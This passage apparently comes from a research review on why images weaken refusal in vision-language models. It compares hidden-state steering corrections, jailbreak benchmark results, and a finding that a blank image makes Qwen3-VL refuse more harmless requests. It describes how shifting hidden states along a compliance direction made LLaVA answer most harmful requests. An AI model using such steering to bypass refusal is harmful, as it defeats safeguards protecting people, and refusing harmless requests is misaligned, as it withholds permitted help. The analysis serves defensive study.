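The signal accounts for about 81% of the change in the Clean LLaVA but none of it in the Mixed one. It does not predict the change in Kimi-VL, and it predicts twice the actual drop in MiMo-VL. In Kimi-VL, the signal separated refused from answered text requests with an AUROC of 0.94, so a good measure of refusal for text can still fail when an image is present.

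Training on VLGuard could have taught the Mixed version a way to refuse that doesn't use the text-only direction. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't apply to Kimi-VL.

### Harmless and harmful images push mostly the same way

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured shifts at three layers in each of five models, including LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 13B. They used prompts from four jailbreak benchmarks and kept only those that the model refused as plain text.

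In all 15 combinations of model and layer, harmless and jailbreak images moved the hidden state in similar average directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.75 and 0.99. Jailbreak images therefore change the hidden state mostly in the same way that any image does. This fits the finding that a blank image can account for most of the loss of refusal in LLaVA.

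Yin and colleagues' classifiers give limited support to their claim that harmful images differ mainly by pushing the hidden state further along the shared direction. Position along that direction separated jailbreak from harmless images with an average AUROC of 0.66. Classifiers that used the whole hidden state averaged 0.988, and removing the shared direction hardly affected them. Most of the information about which kind of image the model received must therefore lie elsewhere in the hidden state.

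They also compared the image's shift with a refusal direction calculated from text-only requests. The cosine between the two was positive in all 15 combinations and averaged 0.35. They interpret this as both directions pointing from refusal towards compliance. On average, the part of the shift along the refusal direction is only about a third as long as the whole shift, so much of the image's effect on the hidden state may be unrelated to refusal.

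### Moving the hidden state back

If the shift weakens refusal, reversing it should restore refusal. Liu and colleagues' correction adds the difference between the text-only hidden state *h*ₜ and the hidden state with a blank or noisy image *h*ᵦ:

$$h_{\text{corrected}}=h+\alpha(h_t-h_b)$$

With *α* = 1, this removes the effect of having any image but keeps what the particular image adds. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests with photographs fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the text-only rate. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

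The correction also worked when the input image was blank, but this is weaker evidence than the results with photographs. With a blank image, *h* equals *h*ᵦ, so the correction puts the text-only hidden state back at the first layer edited. When *α* was set to 2, the hidden states moved outside their normal range and the model malfunctioned. When the researchers edited only layers 5 to 24, the unsafe rate was still 16.9%.

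Wei and colleagues remove only the part of the shift that points towards compliance, and only if it makes up more than a fifth of the shift's length. The table compares this with Liu and colleagues' correction, Wei and colleagues' rerun of that correction, and an experiment in which Yin and colleagues subtracted the average shift from harmless images. All results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Correction | Harmful or unrefused answers, before | After | After using a random direction | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
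|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | 61.5% | 3.2% | Not tested | 68.0% to 66.1% |
| The same correction, rerun by Wei and colleagues | 84.9% | 74.5% | Not tested | 64.0% to 45.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | 84.9% | 12.4% | 84.2% | 64.0%, unchanged |
| Yin and colleagues, layer 16 | 84.1% | 38.1% | 84.1% | 68.9% to 68.4% |

The two results for Liu and colleagues' correction are hard to reconcile. In the rerun, it removed few jailbreaks and cut the score on another general benchmark from 1,755 to 680. The two studies used different harmful requests, but that wouldn't explain why the loss on ScienceQA was 19 points in one and 2 in the other. An inconsistency in Liu and colleagues' paper may have contributed to the discrepancy. One formula adds the difference *h*ₜ − *h*ᵦ to the hidden state, and a later one subtracts it, which would push the hidden state further from text.

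A correction could make the model refuse more requests of every kind and still show only small losses in the other rows, because those benchmarks consist of ordinary questions about pictures, which a model would rarely refuse. None of the three groups tested their corrections on harmless requests that sound risky, where a lower refusal threshold would do the most damage.

#### How much refusal comes back

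Yin and colleagues' results also depend heavily on how they count refusals. Subtracting the image's shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points across the 15 combinations when they used phrase matching, but by only 8 points when they used a language model as judge. The judge already counted 81% to 95% of the uncorrected answers as refusals, while phrase matching counted 11% to 32%. If the judge is right, most of these attacks had failed before the correction.

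By both methods, subtracting the image's shift works better than subtracting a random vector of the same length in 13 of the 15 combinations. The effect is real, but its size is very uncertain. Even with phrase matching, LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate after the correction at layer 16 was 62% in one run and 35% in another that used a different mix of prompts.

No correction was best in every model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction to ignore the image raised refusal to about 71%, more than any edit to the hidden states did, but the same instruction had almost no effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

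Yin and colleagues describe one of the directions they tested as similar to Liu and colleagues' method, but they calculated it from refused and answered text-only requests. Their image-shift correction is much closer to that method. The weak average result for the direction they called similar is therefore not evidence against Liu and colleagues' method.

They also tried to transfer directions between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only pair with hidden states of the same length. The directions were almost unrelated and the transfer failed. This is unsurprising because separately trained models don't necessarily use the same entries of the hidden state for the same purpose. An image could therefore have the same effect on refusal in both models and still produce unrelated vectors.

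#### Adding the image's effect without an image

Removing a shift shows that some of the effect depends on it. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the shift alone is enough to produce the effect. They calculated the average change that a blank image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state at the last input token, in layer 18 of 36. They added this change to the hidden states for requests without an image and subtracted it from those for requests with one.

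| Input and change | Refused, of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---:|
| Text only | 44 |
| Text only, image's shift added | 65 |
| Text only, random direction added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's shift removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random direction removed | 79 |

The image raised refusals by 37. Adding the image's shift to plain text raised them by 21, and removing the shift lowered them by 17. Neither random direction had a clear effect. Changing one vector at one position in one layer therefore reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect.

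This experiment is clean, but it addresses a rather different problem, because the blank image makes Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more often on a set of 100 harmless requests. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with or without the image, so a similar test on those wasn't possible. The result shows that an image can change refusal through the hidden state, but not how a toxic image makes LLaVA comply.

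### Applying the same four tests

Hidden states do better than attention at predicting individual outcomes. Wei and colleagues' direction separated answered requests from refused ones, though it had an advantage because they built it from the difference between the two. They did show that a direction from one dataset works on others. Zhang and colleagues derived their signal from text alone, which made the test harder, and the signal failed in two of five models.

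Results across models are also mixed. Wei and colleagues found larger shifts towards compliance for requests the model answered in all three models they examined closely. But the refusal signal changed with refusal in only three of Zhang and colleagues' five models, and the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 gave different results despite their shared architecture.

The strongest evidence is that altering the hidden state changes the outcome. Wei and colleagues took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and shifted the hidden state by an amount typical of successful jailbreaks. The model then answered 79.9% of them harmfully, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

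This establishes that the direction affects refusal, but it is weak evidence that images act through that direction. Wei et al. defined the direction by whether the model refused, so moving along it would probably change refusal whether or not images normally work that way. Yin et al. and Zhang et al. avoided this circularity by using the shift that an image produces, without selecting it for its effect on refusal. Their experiments are better evidence about images, even though the effects were smaller.

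The random controls are weak because they only rule out the possibility that any shift of that size changes refusal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.01 with any given direction, so it will usually have almost no overlap with any direction the model uses. A stronger control would use a direction that carries information about something else, such as the difference between photographs and drawings.

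### A rival to attention, or the next step?

Image information reaches the text only through attention, so the shift in the hidden state results from attention. The two explanations therefore partly describe different stages of the same process.

The connection is exact for one head in the first layer if the change in position numbers is ignored. Let *S* be the image's share of attention, *y*ₜ the head's output without the image, and *y*ᵢ the average of the image tokens' contributions, weighted by attention within the image. Adding the image scales the text's weights down by 1 − *S*, so the output becomes (1 − *S*)*y*ₜ + *Sy*ᵢ. The change is

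$$\Delta y=S\,(y_i-y_t)$$

The share determines how far the output moves, while the content of the image and text determines the direction. Suppose the projection of *y*ᵢ − *y*ₜ onto the compliance direction is 5. With a share of 0.20, the image pushes the output 1.0 towards compliance, and with a share of 0.25 it pushes the output 1.25. Another image with a projection of 8 would push it 1.6 at a share of 0.20. If the projection were negative, more attention to the image would push the model towards refusal.

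This could explain why the Clean and Mixed versions of LLaVA react in opposite ways to a blank image even if they give it the same share of attention. It would also explain why attention can rise with harmful images in one model and fall in another without a matching change in jailbreaks. Later layers complicate the calculation because the request's tokens also pass on information from the image, but the hidden state at the last position reflects every route that information takes.

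The two accounts conflict only if the attention hypothesis claims that harmful images are effective because of the amount of attention they receive. Researchers could test that claim by giving harmless and toxic images equal shares of attention and comparing how far each shifts the model towards compliance. If the toxic images no longer caused a larger shift, the amount of attention would explain the difference. If they still did, the explanation would have to be the images' content or how the model distributes its attention within them.
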